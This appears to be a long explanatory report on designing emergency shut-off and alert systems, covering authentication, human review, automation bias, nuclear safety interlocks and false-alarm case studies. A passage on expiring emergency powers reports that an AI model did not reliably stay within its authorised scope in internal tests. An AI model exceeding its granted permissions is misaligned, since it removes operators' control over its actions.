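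Both can happen in the same attack. Los Angeles Times' *California city declares a 'state of emergency' after cyberattack on computer systems* (2026) also describes attacks on American water systems, including 30 systems in Minnesota, where officials saw water levels drop dramatically before backups took over. A town that loses its water pressure cannot fight a fire, even if its fire alarms are working.

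The easiest way to silence a system may be to keep setting it off until its operators disable it. This happened in one night in Dallas, where the city switched off all 156 sirens and hoped to restore them by Sunday, with thunderstorms forecast for the following days. In Ukraine, developers suspended their app during a war. Suisun City in California shut down its whole computer network in August 2026 to contain an attack, and its dispatchers had to take emergency calls through the county's centre. Each decision was reasonable, but each temporarily left the public with fewer warnings or a makeshift emergency service.

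Attackers can also mislead the public directly. After the Ukrainian attack, false claims circulated that the app had infected people's phones. The developers called this an attempt to make users delete the app. UA.News' *The Air Raid Alert app has partially resumed operations following a cyberattack* includes advice on reinstalling it, so some users had evidently deleted it. SC Media's *Cyberattacks on emergency systems have become a tool of psychological warfare*, a commentary, argues that trust is now the main target. Its leading example is an Iranian-linked group's claim that it disrupted Israeli air-raid sirens. Nobody has independently verified the claim, but it could still make some people doubt the sirens.

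The best defence against forced silence is the ability to cut off one channel and keep the rest. Kyiv's street sirens and national alert system kept working while the app was down, and some residents recognised the false alerts by checking Telegram. A second, separate warning system costs money even in years when nobody needs it. The gas company could instead divide its controller's inputs so that the duty engineer can block remote orders without turning off the seismometers. It should also rehearse blocking only the remote orders, because an engineer under pressure will probably turn off everything.

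### Authentication when the network is down

A disaster can break the network that authentication depends on. A controller can check a signature offline if it already has the sender's public key, but it needs a connection to receive new keys, to receive notice that an old key has been stolen, and perhaps to keep its clock right. If keys expire after a day without contact, a longer outage could leave the controller rejecting every valid message. Keys that never expire avoid this problem, but a stolen key then keeps working on a disconnected controller until a technician visits.

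Lee and colleagues warn that overly complex protection could do more harm than the forged alerts it prevents. They suggest that phones could ignore alerts until they have authenticated the network, but then people without a valid subscription would get no alerts, and others would miss them while their phones were switching between masts. For older, unsigned alerts, they suggest that phones could display the message with a note that they couldn't verify it. This is a sensible compromise for people because they can check the alert themselves by looking out of the window or turning on the radio.

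A gas valve either closes or stays open, so the company has to decide whether to require authentication before closing it. Suppose authentication wrongly rejected enough readings for the controller to miss another 3% of damaging earthquakes, which would cost about $117,000 a year. Dropping authentication would save money only if forged signals then caused fewer than one closure in 43 years, or one in 94 years if the attacker waited for the coldest months. With these invented figures, the company should keep authentication. A system whose false activations are nearly harmless, such as one that opens fire-station doors, should lean toward accepting unverified signals.

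The company also can't relax the checks during an outage, because an attacker could then cause an outage to get past them. The backup equipment at the hijacked radio stations was weaker than it needed to be because nobody expected to rely on it. When the network fails, the gas controller can keep acting on readings from seismometers wired directly to it and refuse all remote orders. The duty engineer would then have to send someone with a key to the inlet valves, over roads that the earthquake may have blocked.

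## Deciding when a person should confirm or veto

So far, the duty engineer in the gas district has only handled what the controller can't, such as a stuck valve or a network outage. The company could also involve the engineer in every closure. The engineer might catch a false trigger by checking the readings first, but this takes time, and gas keeps feeding any fires in the meantime.

### What happens if nobody answers

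The company can choose between three arrangements. With approval, the valves close only after the engineer agrees. With a veto window, they close unless the engineer objects within a fixed period after the trigger. With notification, they close at once and the engineer receives a message. The arrangements differ mainly when the engineer is asleep, busy or cut off, because the valves then stay open under approval but close under the other two.

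| Arrangement | If nobody answers | Error that silence can cause | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval | Nothing happens | Missed activation | Reopening the gas valves |
| Veto window | The system acts when the window closes | False activation | Switching off power hours before a forecast storm |
| Notification | The system has already acted | None, but nobody starts to repair the harm | Braking a train |

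Sharma and Pursiainen describe similar arrangements, which engineers usually call human in the loop, on the loop and out of the loop. They recommend human approval for high-consequence decisions, such as restoring a service, and full automation where people are physically too slow, as in balancing a power grid within milliseconds. A gas closure is both high-consequence and urgent, so these criteria don't settle whether it should wait for approval. Sharma and Pursiainen also describe a fourth arrangement, in which people set the goals, limits and thresholds in advance, as the engineers did when they wrote the district's trigger condition.

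### What a review is worth

Suppose the gas company still had its single sensor, with 0.019 real triggers and 0.5 false ones a year, and required a person to approve each closure. The reviewer accepts 95% of real triggers and rejects 80% of false ones. The delay reduces the fire losses avoided by a closure in a damaging earthquake from $200 million to $150 million. All these figures are invented.

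- Real closures: 0.019 × 95% = 0.018 a year, which avoid $2.7 million in losses.
- False closures: 0.5 × 20% = 0.1 a year.
- Relighting after both kinds: 0.118 × $5 million = $0.6 million.

The net gain is $2.1 million a year, compared with $1.2 million without a review. The result depends heavily on the reviewer and on the trigger:

| Trigger | Reviewer | Net gain per year |
|---|---|---|
| One sensor | None | $1.2 million |
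| One sensor | Rejects 80% of false triggers | $2.1 million |
| One sensor | Rejects 20% of false triggers | $0.6 million |
| 2-out-of-3 voting, 0.025 false triggers a year | None | $3.7 million |
| 2-out-of-3 voting, 0.025 false triggers a year | Rejects 80% of false triggers | $2.7 million |

Confirmation helps a poor trigger and can harm a good one. Let *f* and *q* be the yearly numbers of false and real triggers, *r* the share of false triggers that the reviewer rejects, *a* the share of real ones the reviewer accepts, and *D* the loss that the delay adds. With C and L as before, a review pays when

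*f* × *r* × C > *q* × [*D* + (1 − *a*) × (L − *D* − C)].

A reviewer prevents some relighting costs, but the review adds fire damage, both from the delay and from real triggers that the reviewer wrongly rejects. With one sensor, the review saves $2.0 million in relighting and adds $1.1 million in fire damage. The review costs more than it saves if the reviewer rejects less than about 44% of false triggers, or if false triggers come less often than about once in four years.

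With voting, the left side falls to $100,000 because few false triggers remain to reject. Even an instant review would then lose money, since rejecting 5% of real triggers would cost about $194,000 a year.

Keeping a reviewer on call is also a rather expensive alternative to improving the trigger. As calculated earlier, raising the single sensor's threshold brought the net gain to $2.3 million a year without anyone on call. Reviews make more sense for the wildfire cameras, which raise false alarms every day.

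These figures hold only if the reviewer always answers. Suppose that, with a single sensor, the engineer answers on every ordinary day but can't be reached in half of all damaging earthquakes because the shaking has cut the phone lines. Requiring approval then yields only $0.8 million a year, less than no review at all. A veto window of the same length yields $2.2 million, because the valves close when the engineer can't answer. If the company keeps its single sensor, it should choose the veto window. If it uses voting, it should let the valves close and notify the engineer.

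### Petrov and the five missiles

In the best-known case of a person rejecting a false alarm, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was the duty officer on 26 September 1983 at the command centre for Oko, the Soviet Union's satellite system for detecting missile launches. The system reported that the United States had launched an intercontinental missile, and then up to four more. Petrov's job was to report an attack to his superiors, but he judged the reports false and waited for confirmation, which never came. Sunlight had reflected off high clouds above North Dakota at a rare angle to the satellites, and the software had classified the reflections as launches.

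Petrov later gave several reasons for his judgement, most of them based on knowledge that didn't come from the satellites. He had learned that an American attack would be all-out, so five missiles made little sense. He knew the system was new and didn't fully trust it. The warning had passed through 30 layers of verification faster than he thought plausible. Ground radar, an independent source, still showed nothing after several minutes. But he said in 2013 that he had never been sure at the time.

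People disagree about how close the world came to war. Bruce Blair, a specialist in nuclear command, thought that Soviet leaders would have retaliated if they had been told of an attack and had a couple of minutes to decide. Podvig points out that there were at least three more layers of assessment above Petrov's command centre, and argues that the Soviet Union would have waited for nuclear explosions before retaliating. Russia's mission to the United Nations said in 2006 that a launch decision required confirmation from several systems. If Podvig and the mission are right, Petrov was one check among several, which would be a better design than relying on one officer.

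Petrov's decision was right, but it doesn't show that human review works in general. A reviewer who caught only one false alarm in 20 would still have a 5% chance of catching the first. The outcome also depended on who was on duty. Petrov thought that his civilian training had helped him and that his colleagues, all professional soldiers, would have reported an attack. Most importantly, we can't tell from the incident how he would have handled a real attack. An officer who dismissed every warning would have had the same perfect record, because no attack came. The gas company could misjudge its engineers in the same way, since one who rejected every trigger could look excellent for decades until the first damaging earthquake.

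The crew of the American warship USS Vincennes made the opposite error in 1988, when it shot down an Iranian airliner. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) reports that the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, and that the crew rejected the identification under extreme stress.

### How often people follow wrong advice

Experiments can count both kinds of error. Automation bias is the tendency to defer to a machine's advice more than it deserves. Kahn and colleagues tested for it with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, and 702 university-educated people aged 25 or younger from nine countries. Each person classified ten aircraft as friendly or hostile, with a time limit of 7 or 10 seconds. In most rounds, the person then saw a recommendation from an AI or a human analyst and could change their answer. The recommendation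 could be wrong.

In the easier rounds, where the picture contained enough information to find the right answer, cadets switched to a wrong AI answer in 3.9% of all trials with AI advice, right or wrong, and the public did so in 9.0%. In trials where the advice was wrong, the rates were about 8% for cadets and 18% for the public, according to the paper's statistical model. The paper also reports that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45% of trials, but it counts everyone who didn't switch as rejecting the advice. The number of trials suggests that this includes people whose first answer was already correct.

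The cadets' training may explain why they did better, but the experiment can't show that. The public took the test in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, and nobody was randomly assigned to military training. Cadets switched more often when they read that their adviser had undergone extensive testing (8.5% of trials) than when they read that it was still in testing (4.6%).

Experts make such errors too, even on familiar work. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the share of tumour cells in 20 images, first alone and then, two weeks later, with an AI's estimate. Half the images in each round had a time limit. The AI improved accuracy overall, but in 7% of cases its wrong advice overturned a correct first estimate. Time pressure made these errors larger but not more frequent. More experienced participants relied on the AI less.

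*To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (2025) has the setting closest to an emergency. In this experiment, 35 clinicians from six American hospital systems listened to simulated cases of injured children while a clock counted down, and decided whether each patient needed a blood transfusion or brain surgery. In some cases a display summarised the patient's data, and in others it also gave recommendations, of which 75% were correct. Recommendations raised the odds of a correct decision by 80% compared with no support. The summary alone produced no clear improvement.

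In this experiment, clinicians had answered and moved on before the recommendation appeared in 134 of the 408 decisions that had one, so it had little chance to mislead or help them. Of the 71 wrong recommendations that did appear in time, only two made someone abandon a correct answer, although six more preceded a wrong first answer. Twelve of the 35 participants said they ignored the recommendations altogether.

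Whether people see an AI's advice before or after making their own decision seems to matter most when time is short. *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* describes two earlier experiments with non-experts. In one, people saw an AI prediction first and were better at moving away from wrong predictions when they had more time. In the other, people decided first and accepted the AI's later advice more often when they had more time. Under time pressure, people tended to keep the AI's prediction in the first experiment and their own decision in the second.

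Automation bias is not inevitable, and much of the evidence for it comes from people with little at stake. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found it and four that didn't. The evidence for the bias was much weaker when experts worked on tasks from their own jobs.

These results make an 80% rejection rate plausible for the gas district, but they don't establish it. Most participants formed their own judgement before receiving advice, and they received wrong advice often enough to expect it. A gas engineer would hear the alarm before forming a judgement, perhaps once in two years, and would know that hesitating might let a fire spread.

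The engineer might also reject real triggers. Nearly all of the single sensor's triggers are false, so an engineer who learned from experience would come to expect false alarms. If that engineer accepted fewer than about 62% of real triggers, the review would do more harm than good, even if it rejected 80% of false ones.

### Human control of nuclear launches

Several governments have promised to keep people in control of the use of nuclear weapons, but their policies cover different steps. On 16 November 2024, China and the United States affirmed the need to "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". Under this wording, an AI could detect an attack, estimate its size and recommend a response, as long as a person made the final decision. France and the United Kingdom have a broader policy, which covers "all actions critical to informing and executing sovereign decisions",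 so people must also be involved in the steps that inform the decision.

The UN General Assembly resolution *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (1 December 2025) demands human control and oversight of nuclear command, control and communications systems, including those that use AI. It also urges nuclear-armed states to publish policies stating that such systems "will not autonomously initiate decisions on the use of nuclear weapons".

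The Assembly adopted the resolution by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions, according to a United Nations record. France, Israel, North Korea, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States voted against it. *Global Governance of the AI–Nuclear Nexus* (Mennesson and Harjani, 2026) notes that every nuclear-weapon state either opposed it or abstained.

Three of the six countries that voted against the nuclear resolution had themselves affirmed the principle of human control, so their votes weren't necessarily against that principle. *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* (Klare, 2025) quotes the American delegation's objection to a "global governance regime" with centralised control over the technology. The delegation was explaining its position on a companion resolution on military AI, but the same objection may explain the nuclear vote.

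Attempts to turn the principle into a wider agreement made little progress in 2026. Negotiators at the review conference of the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty dropped a passage on AI in nuclear command from their draft. Only Russia had opposed the passage in earlier versions, according to InDepthNews. Even with the passage gone, the conference ended on 22 May without an agreed document, mainly because of a dispute over Iran (Flatoff and Kimball, 2026, *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes*). In December, the 75 parties to the treaty banning nuclear weapons called for human control of all such weapons. All nine nuclear-armed countries boycotted that meeting, according to WPXI's *UN conference urges nuclear nations to ensure human control of all weapons*.

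None of the quoted commitments specifies how long the person must have to decide, what evidence they must see, or whether they can realistically refuse. A government could therefore keep its promise with an approver who always agrees. Kahn and colleagues describe a related worry among scholars of military AI, that decision-support systems will turn officers into passive recipients of a machine's output. They reply that an officer who follows an order to trust the software isn't showing automation bias, because the fault lies with whoever gave the order. That distinction is fair, but an approver who always defers to the software adds no safety, whether they do so out of bias or under orders.

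An approver who accepts every trigger can be worse than no approver. In the gas district with one sensor, an engineer who did this after the usual delay would reduce the net gain from $1.2 million a year to about $0.3 million, because the engineer would delay the response without stopping any false triggers.

Even a compliant approver adds some protection if they sometimes refuse. They might stop an absurd order, and an attacker has one more person to deceive. The owner can test whether the approver ever refuses by including false alarms in drills and counting the refusals.

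### What a reviewer needs

A reviewer needs to see the readings that caused the trigger. A World Bank disaster specialist told a panel reported by ADF Magazine that AI models often present a very definitive answer despite the uncertainty behind it. A screen that displays only "damaging earthquake, close valves?" hides that uncertainty from the engineer. The gas company should show a map of the 12 seismometers, with each one's reading and communications link. An engineer could then notice if all the votes came over one link, as three of the five did in Nevada. If there are a few seconds available, the map should appear before the controller's conclusion, so that the engineer forms an opinion first.

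Better displays have limits, as the clinicians' results with the data summary suggest. A reviewer who sees only the seismometer readings can do little more than repeat the vote. Petrov could check the ground radar, and the gas engineer needs an equally independent source, such as the pipe pressures or a call to a fire station. An engineer whose control room is inside the district can check even faster, because damaging shaking would be hard to miss.

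Drills matter more as the trigger improves. With 2-out-of-3 voting, the controller triggers about once in 22 years, so many engineers would never make a real decision in their careers. Drills should mix real and false cases unpredictably, or engineers will learn to give the same answer every time.

The reviewer must also be free to refuse, and refusing should be as easy as agreeing. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people checked an AI's labels and corrected fewer errors when a correction took extra effort. If approval takes one click and refusal needs a written reason, reviewers will approve more often than the evidence justifies. The reviewer can write the reason afterwards.

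Fear of blame has a similar effect. Clinicians in *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* worried about legal consequences if they overrode a recommendation, especially one that stayed in the patient's record. A surgical trainee expected to be more afraid of contradicting the AI in a real emergency. The EU's AI Act, as Sharma and Pursiainen summarise it, requires overseers of high-risk systems to have the necessary competence, training and authority. An engineer who expects to be fired for one wrong refusal lacks that authority in practice, even if the job description grants it.

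The choice between approval and veto also affects how people assign blame. Research cited by Kahn and colleagues finds that people blame harmful inaction less than equally harmful action, so a frightened engineer may fail to act in time. If the shutoff needs approval, that leaves the gas on in a real earthquake, whereas with a veto window it lets a false trigger close the valves. In the gas district, a false shutoff costs $5 million, far less than the up to $200 million a delayed one could cost in a real earthquake.

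Petrov's superiors praised him, then reprimanded him for failing to keep the duty log during the alarm. By his account, he received no reward because the incident had embarrassed the people responsible for the system, and rewarding him would have meant punishing them. Before the first alarm, the gas company should commit in writing to judging a refusal by the evidence the engineer had at the time.

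## Limiting, cancelling and recovering from an activation

No vote, guard or reviewer stops every false activation. Even with 2-out-of-3 voting, the gas company in the invented district would wrongly cut off 100,000 homes about once in 40 years. The company can reduce the harm from such a mistake by limiting the controller's first action and by planning in advance how to stop and undo a closure.

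### Closing the gas in steps

Staged activation means starting with small, reversible steps and requiring stronger evidence for each further step. Android's quieter and louder earthquake alerts are a simple version. Suppose the gas district has four zones, each with 25,000 homes, its own valve and three of the 12 seismometers. The controller could then work through the steps below. All the figures are invented.

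| Step | Evidence required | Added cost | Added fire losses avoided in a damaging earthquake | Break-even probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower the pressure | Any two seismometers on separate links vote | $50,000 | $10 million | 0.5% |
| Close the zone that shakes hardest | Two of its three seismometers vote, on separate links | $1.25 million | $80 million | 1.6% |
| Close the other three zones | The district-wide vote, plus confirmation from something other than a seismometer | $3.75 million | $110 million | 3.4% |

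The last column applies the cost-loss rule to each step separately. Closing the last three zones requires a higher probability than the 2.5% needed to close the whole district at once, because the earlier steps avoid 45% of the losses for about a quarter of the cost.

The confirmation could be falling pressure in the pipes, or the duty engineer pressing a button. Suppose requiring it limits four in five false activations to one zone and never prevents a needed closure. False activations then cost about $52,000 a year instead of $126,000. But the other three zones keep feeding fires while the controller waits. If each ten seconds of waiting adds $2.2 million of damage in a real earthquake, every ten seconds of delay costs an average of $44,000 a year, so requiring confirmation saves money only if it takes less than about 17 seconds. A company that can't get reliable confirmation that fast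 should let the district-wide vote close all four zones at once.

The staged controller would also close the worst-hit zone if an earthquake broke pipes in only part of the district, a case the district-wide vote would miss.

The early steps have to be as mild in practice as they seem. If the controller lowered the pressure enough to put out flames, crews would have to visit every home, and the $50,000 step would cost as much as a full closure.

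### How Sandia keeps nuclear weapons from arming by accident

An interlock is a device that enforces an arming condition. Some of the strictest published examples come from Sandia National Laboratories, which supplies the arming, firing and safety systems of American nuclear weapons. Sandia works from the premise that a weapon must always work when needed and never otherwise (Sandia Lab News, 2013).

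An accident can resemble deliberate use. In January 1961, a B-52 bomber broke up in flight near Goldsboro, North Carolina. Two nuclear bombs fell out, and one bomb's parachute opened. *A Robust Approach to Nuclear Weapon Safety* (Donnell, 2011) explains that an accidental drop puts a bomb through essentially the same conditions as a deliberate one. Sensors that measure only the fall can't distinguish the two, so Sandia's engineers added a signal that expresses human intent.

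The unique signal used in nuclear weapons is a fixed sequence of events. It is often 24 events long, and each event is one of two types. Spray and Cooper (1993), in *The Unique Signal Concept for Detonation Safety in Nuclear Weapons*, describe it as a maze in which every junction offers two directions and a single wrong turn is final. The signal goes to a strong link, a rugged mechanical switch that blocks the energy needed for detonation. The switch checks one event at a time. A correct event moves it forward one position, and a wrong one locks it with the energy still blocked.

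A random source would get 24 such choices right about once in 17 million attempts, but damaged electronics don't fail randomly. A scorched circuit board may repeat the same pulse or produce some other regular signal that depends on its layout. Spray and Cooper therefore choose patterns that any such signal is less likely to match than a random one. They also insist that no equipment along the way store the pattern, because a fire could then release all of it at once.

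Weapons typically have two strong links, each with its own pattern. *The History of Nuclear Weapon Safety Devices* (Plummer and Greenwood, 1998) names the first pair the "intent" and "trajectory" strong links. The trajectory link reflects the older idea that a weapon should arm only after a real flight. According to Crawford (2023), an early warhead, the W-25, received a sensing device that let it fire only under conditions typical of actual use. For a missile warhead, the condition can be launch acceleration.

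Strong links eventually fail too, for example in a long fuel fire. Designers therefore add a weak link, a part that the weapon needs to detonate and that fails early in an accident. A common choice is a capacitor made of materials that melt at a fairly low temperature. *The Enhanced Nuclear Detonation Safety Theme* (Wolfgang, 2012) compares the pair to a steel padlock and an ice cream bar in the same fire. The ice cream melts long before the padlock softens, just as the weak link is designed to disable the weapon before the strong link fails.

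Since 1968, the official limit on the chance of a nuclear detonation has been one in a million per accident. Nobody could test enough parts to prove that a single device meets that limit. Two devices in series can meet it if each has a one in a thousand chance of failing and they fail independently. Sandia uses a different mechanism in each device so that a single cause is less likely to make both fail.

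These are the laboratory's own accounts of its designs, and the accident record supports them less than it seems to. American nuclear weapons were involved in 32 accidents between 1950 and 1980, and none caused a nuclear detonation. But Sandia only began work on the unique signal in the early 1970s, so the record mostly reflects older weapons. The history of those older designs may be more useful evidence. Engineers had assumed that solder would melt in a fire and break the circuit, making the weapon safe. Tests later showed that burnt wiring and circuit boards behaved unpredictably and could carry power to switches that were supposed to stay off. A designer who expects a gas valve to fail harmlessly in a fire should check that assumption.

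### What carries over to civil systems

The unique signal would also suit the gas valve. A short circuit can close a valve that responds to any voltage on a wire, but it is very unlikely to close one that responds only to a particular sequence. Because no person is there to supply the sequence, the gas controller has to store it, and a fault in the controller could then send all of it. The company could split the sequence between the controller and the guard so that neither can complete it alone. The company would also need the authentication described earlier, because Sandia's patterns protect against accidents but are usually unclassified, so a forger could copy one.

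The guard that checks for 50 gal of shaking before a learned model can close the gas valves is a civil counterpart to the flight sensors. The lock that allows only one attempt is less suitable for these valves. If one garbled event locked the valve, the gas would stay on during the earthquake, so the valve should discard a faulty sequence and accept a fresh one.

Weak links mostly don't carry over to civil systems. A nuclear weapon has to remain safe after an accident but no longer has to work, whereas a gas shut-off has to work in the conditions that damage it. A part that disabled its controller in violent shaking would guarantee a missed activation. Wolfgang compares a weak link to the small tube in a fire sprinkler head, which also fails early in a fire, but the tube's failure releases the water. In civil systems, early failure is useful when it starts the protective action and a mistake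 has little effect. A valve at each home that closed when a part melted would meet both conditions, since a faulty valve would cut off only one household.

The one-in-a-million standard doesn't apply here either, because each barrier in series occasionally blocks a real activation. That is acceptable when an unwanted detonation could destroy a city, but in the gas district, each extra 1% of damaging earthquakes missed costs about $39,000 a year.

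### Limits on area, number and time

An activation that has started can still be kept small by fixed limits that no message or model can change.

The most obvious limit on an activation is its area. When American wireless alerts began in 2012, phone companies generally had to target them no more precisely than a county. *Ensuring Effective and Reliable Alerts and Warnings* (Fowlkes, 2018) describes how the FCC later required companies to match the affected area as closely as they could, then voted to require that alerts reach no more than a tenth of a mile beyond it by November 2019. In the gas district, the equivalent limit is one zone until the controller has confirmation.

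A cap on the number of activations stops a fault from triggering the same action repeatedly. The controller might be allowed to close each valve once, after which it has to call the duty engineer. Public alerts need an expiry time, as the district's closing orders do. In 2018 the FCC required broadcasters' equipment to reject alerts whose expiry time falls outside set limits, according to NPSTC's *FCC Seeks to Improve Reliability of Emergency Alerts*.

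Emergency powers need an expiry time as well, especially when an AI agent holds them. During an earthquake, an operator might let an agent reroute gas, hire contractors or send crews without approval. If that permission lasts until someone withdraws it, the agent could keep it after the emergency because the operator is busy, asleep or cut off. An expiry time ends the permission without anyone having to act. *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (Reuters, 2026) says that OpenAI held back the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. The software around the agent therefore has to enforce the expiry, and only a person should be able to renew the permission.

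A permission could expire halfway through a job, for instance after the agent has cut off a damaged main but before it has switched a hospital to its reserve supply. The designer can reduce this risk by letting the agent finish a short, fixed list of tasks after the expiry while blocking any new ones. The expiry is still a drawback if the operator is out of reach for days, though a small one in the gas district, where the fixed rule closes the valves without the agent.

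### Los Angeles County: the area that went missing

On 9 January 2025, officials in Los Angeles County tried to warn people near the Kenneth Fire to prepare to evacuate, but at 3:56 p.m. the warning went to the whole county, which has nearly 10 million residents. *Congressman Robert Garcia Releases Oversight Report on Lessons From Kenneth Fire False* (2025), his office's summary of a congressional inquiry, blames the county's alerting software. The outline of the evacuation area never reached the wireless alert channel, and the software gave staff no warning that it was missing. The tenth-of-a-mile limit on how far an alert may spill over its boundary didn't help, because this alert had no boundary.

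In effect, the software defaulted to alerting everyone when the area was missing. Refusing to send the alert would also have been dangerous, because the people near the fire needed the warning. The better default is to stop and ask staff immediately. The supplier, Genasys, has since added a prompt that warns staff when a message is about to go to the whole county, according to Los Angeles County (2025).

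Staff cancelled the alert in less than three minutes, according to the Office of Congressman Robert Garcia, and a correction followed 20 minutes later. That is quick for such an incident (Japan's weather agency took eight minutes to withdraw its false warning of October 2026). Yet phones kept showing alerts for days after the county's software and outside trackers showed none active. The county first passed on an explanation that phone masts had released stored messages when their power returned. The later inquiry instead found overloaded networks, long alert durations and messages without unique identifiers. Without an identifier, a phone presumably can't recognise a message it has already shown.

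Genasys believes that a network disruption caused the original error, but nobody managed to reproduce the fault. According to KNX News' *L.A. County report on fire alerting ignores major glitch during emergency*, the 130-page review that the county commissioned left out the incident. An official explained that the review covered only two other fires.

### Hawaii and Ontario: no way to take it back

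During a drill at 8:07 a.m. on 13 January 2018, the Hawaii Emergency Management Agency mistakenly warned the whole state of an incoming ballistic missile and added that this was not a drill. The employee who sent the alert had mistaken the exercise for a real attack, and the procedures let one person send it alone, according to *Hawaii False Missile Alert*, an FCC official's testimony to the Senate (McGinnis, 2018).

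The Hawaii Emergency Management Agency quickly realised that its missile alert of January 13, 2018 was a mistake, but it took 13 minutes to deny the attack on social media and 38 minutes to send a correction to phones and broadcasters (Benton Institute, *Report and Recommendations on Hawaii Emergency Management Agency January 13, 2018 False*). *All-Hazards Preparedness Improvement Action Plan and Report* (Hara, 2018), the review ordered by Hawaii's governor, found that the alert system had no message for a false alarm, so staff had to create a new event code while the public was panicking. Hara called the lack of a prepared response the main reason for the delay. The missile checklist also didn't include a call to the agency's press officer.

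Ontario had a procedure for correcting a false alert but took nearly three times as long to send the correction. At 7:23 a.m. on 12 January 2020, a duty officer in the province's emergency centre sent a warning of an incident at the Pickering nuclear power station. The officer was doing the test that began every shift and thought the training system was open. It looked much like the live system and accepted the same password. The officer noticed the error immediately, but the correction went out 108 minutes after the warning.

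The Government of Ontario published a timeline of what happened in between:

- At 7:25 a supervisor told the officer to follow the cancellation procedure. The officer's colleague didn't know what it was.
- By 7:47 Pelmorex, the company that runs the alert system, had advised that the alert had expired and that nothing more was necessary.
- At 8:06 the power station's operator announced on Twitter that the alert was an error.
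- From 8:08 to 8:35 two supervisors exchanged messages about whether a second alert should sound on phones.
- At 8:43 a senior official approved the wording, and at 8:48 the minister's office asked for a small change.
- At 9:11 the officer sent the correction.

The centre's written policy already covered the supervisors' question, requiring an "end alert" message in the same format as the original, including after an error. Nobody mentioned the policy that morning, and nobody had prepared a template for the message. People spoke of retracting, cancelling, ending, correcting and pulling down the alert, and no two documents used the same word for the same thing. Two months earlier, trainees had brought up the Hawaii alert, but their instructors had given them no specific instructions for a similar case.

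Pelmorex gave its advice because it thought a second loud alert would further damage trust in the system. That concern is reasonable when few people have noticed the alert. It is much weaker when people across a whole province have read about a nuclear incident on their phones, because letting the alert expire ends the broadcast without telling anyone that the message was false. Cabinet officials worried that morning that other channels wouldn't reach as many people. McGinnis likewise concluded from Hawaii that a correction has to go out promptly over the same systems as the false alert.

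Ontario now requires an immediate end-alert message after an error, and has given the live and training systems separate logins.

### Stopping a closure and getting the gas back

These cases lead to a few additions to the gas company's trigger condition, which so far specifies when the valves close but barely covers reversing that decision.

The company should write its cancellation message now, in every language its customers need, and authorise the duty engineer to send it without asking anyone. In Ontario, approving and editing a few sentences took longer than Hawaii's entire delay. The message should go to the same homes as the closure notice, over the same channels. Because correcting the mistake doesn't bring back the gas, the message has to say more than an all-clear does. It has to tell residents that there was no earthquake damage, that the gas is still off, and that they must not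 try to restore it themselves.

A stop command should cancel orders that haven't reached a valve and leave closed valves closed. If the engineer issues it after one zone has shut, that zone stays shut and gas keeps flowing to the other three. Each order needs its own number so that a valve can reject a cancelled order that arrives late. The company must test the stop command on real valves. A technician can let a valve turn a little, cancel the order, and check that the valve halts with the gas still flowing.

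Next, the controller must not close the valves again for the same reason. After a fault like the one in Nevada, the bad link may keep sending false readings, and a controller that returned straight to waiting would collect a new set of votes within seconds. Disarming the controller prevents this but leaves the homes unprotected. On an ordinary day, the expected loss from going without the shut-off is about $11,000, so disarming pays if the chance of another $5 million false closure that day is above roughly 0.2%. If a real but harmless tremor caused the false activation, the chance of a damaging earthquake in the next day may be higher. If that chance has risen to 1%, for example, disarming has an expected cost of $2 million and pays only if another false closure is more than 40% likely. Where possible, the engineer should exclude the faulty link, restart the vote count and keep the rest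 of the system armed.

Restoring service is the slowest part. Even when the company knows that no earthquake happened, it can't just reopen the valves, because flames have gone out across the district and some appliances could let unburnt gas into the rooms. Crews first have to close the tap at each home. They can then refill the pipes of one zone and check for a drop in pressure, which would reveal a leak. If the pressure holds, they go from home to home to inspect the appliances and relight them. After a real earthquake, they also have to inspect and repair the pipes before refilling them.

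Suppose 500 technicians can each deal with 20 homes a day. The whole district then takes ten days and a single zone takes two and a half. In January, the wait may matter more to residents than the relighting bill. The company will be under pressure to skip inspections, especially after a closure that was its own mistake, so the inspection rule should allow no exception for false activations. Crews should start with the zone that has the most people who can't keep warm without gas. The controller must be armed again before that zone gets its gas back, since an aftershock could break pipes the crews have just checked.

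## Testing the system and judging it ready

Before the gas company connects the controller to real valves, it needs evidence that the controller will close them when it should and leave them open otherwise. Running the system and waiting for mistakes would take far too long.

### What quiet years can prove

Suppose false activations arrive at random, at an average rate of λ a year. The chance of seeing none in T years is e^(−λT), which falls to 5% when λT is about 3. After T years without a false activation, the 95% upper bound on the yearly rate is therefore

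λ = 3/T.

The district's voting rule should produce about 0.025 false activations a year. To show that the rate is below that figure, the company would need 120 years (3/0.025) without a false activation. A single one during that time would raise the requirement to about 190 years.

Twelve districts with identical controllers could accumulate 120 system-years in ten years, but only if conditions are similar everywhere and nobody changes the software. A fault that appears only in rare conditions can also go unnoticed through quiet years, as the missing 700 km rule in Japan's warning software did.

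A weaker claim takes much less time to support. The hypothetical shut-off is worth having if false activations stay below about 0.78 a year, and just under four years without one would show that the rate is that low.

Missed activations are harder to rule out. The controller would have to catch 59 damaging earthquakes in a row to show that it misses fewer than 5% of them. At one such earthquake every 50 years, that would take 2,950 years, so almost all the evidence about misses has to come from tests.

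### From recordings to real valves

The cheapest test is to replay past earthquakes through the controller. If it caught 59 damaging earthquakes without a miss, that would support the 5% claim, provided that they were separate earthquakes and the engineers hadn't used them to choose the threshold. Twelve recordings of the same earthquake count for little more than one. The company should also replay at least a year of recorded noise from the district, including lorries, quarry blasts and roadworks.

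Recordings of the largest earthquakes are scarce, so engineers have to use recordings from other countries or simulate them. ShakeAlert's test collection now includes Japanese earthquakes and a growing number of synthetic ones, according to McGuire and colleagues. A simulated magnitude 8 earthquake can reveal that the software fails, but passing the test is weaker evidence that it works, because the engineers may have built the same mistaken assumption into the simulation and the controller.

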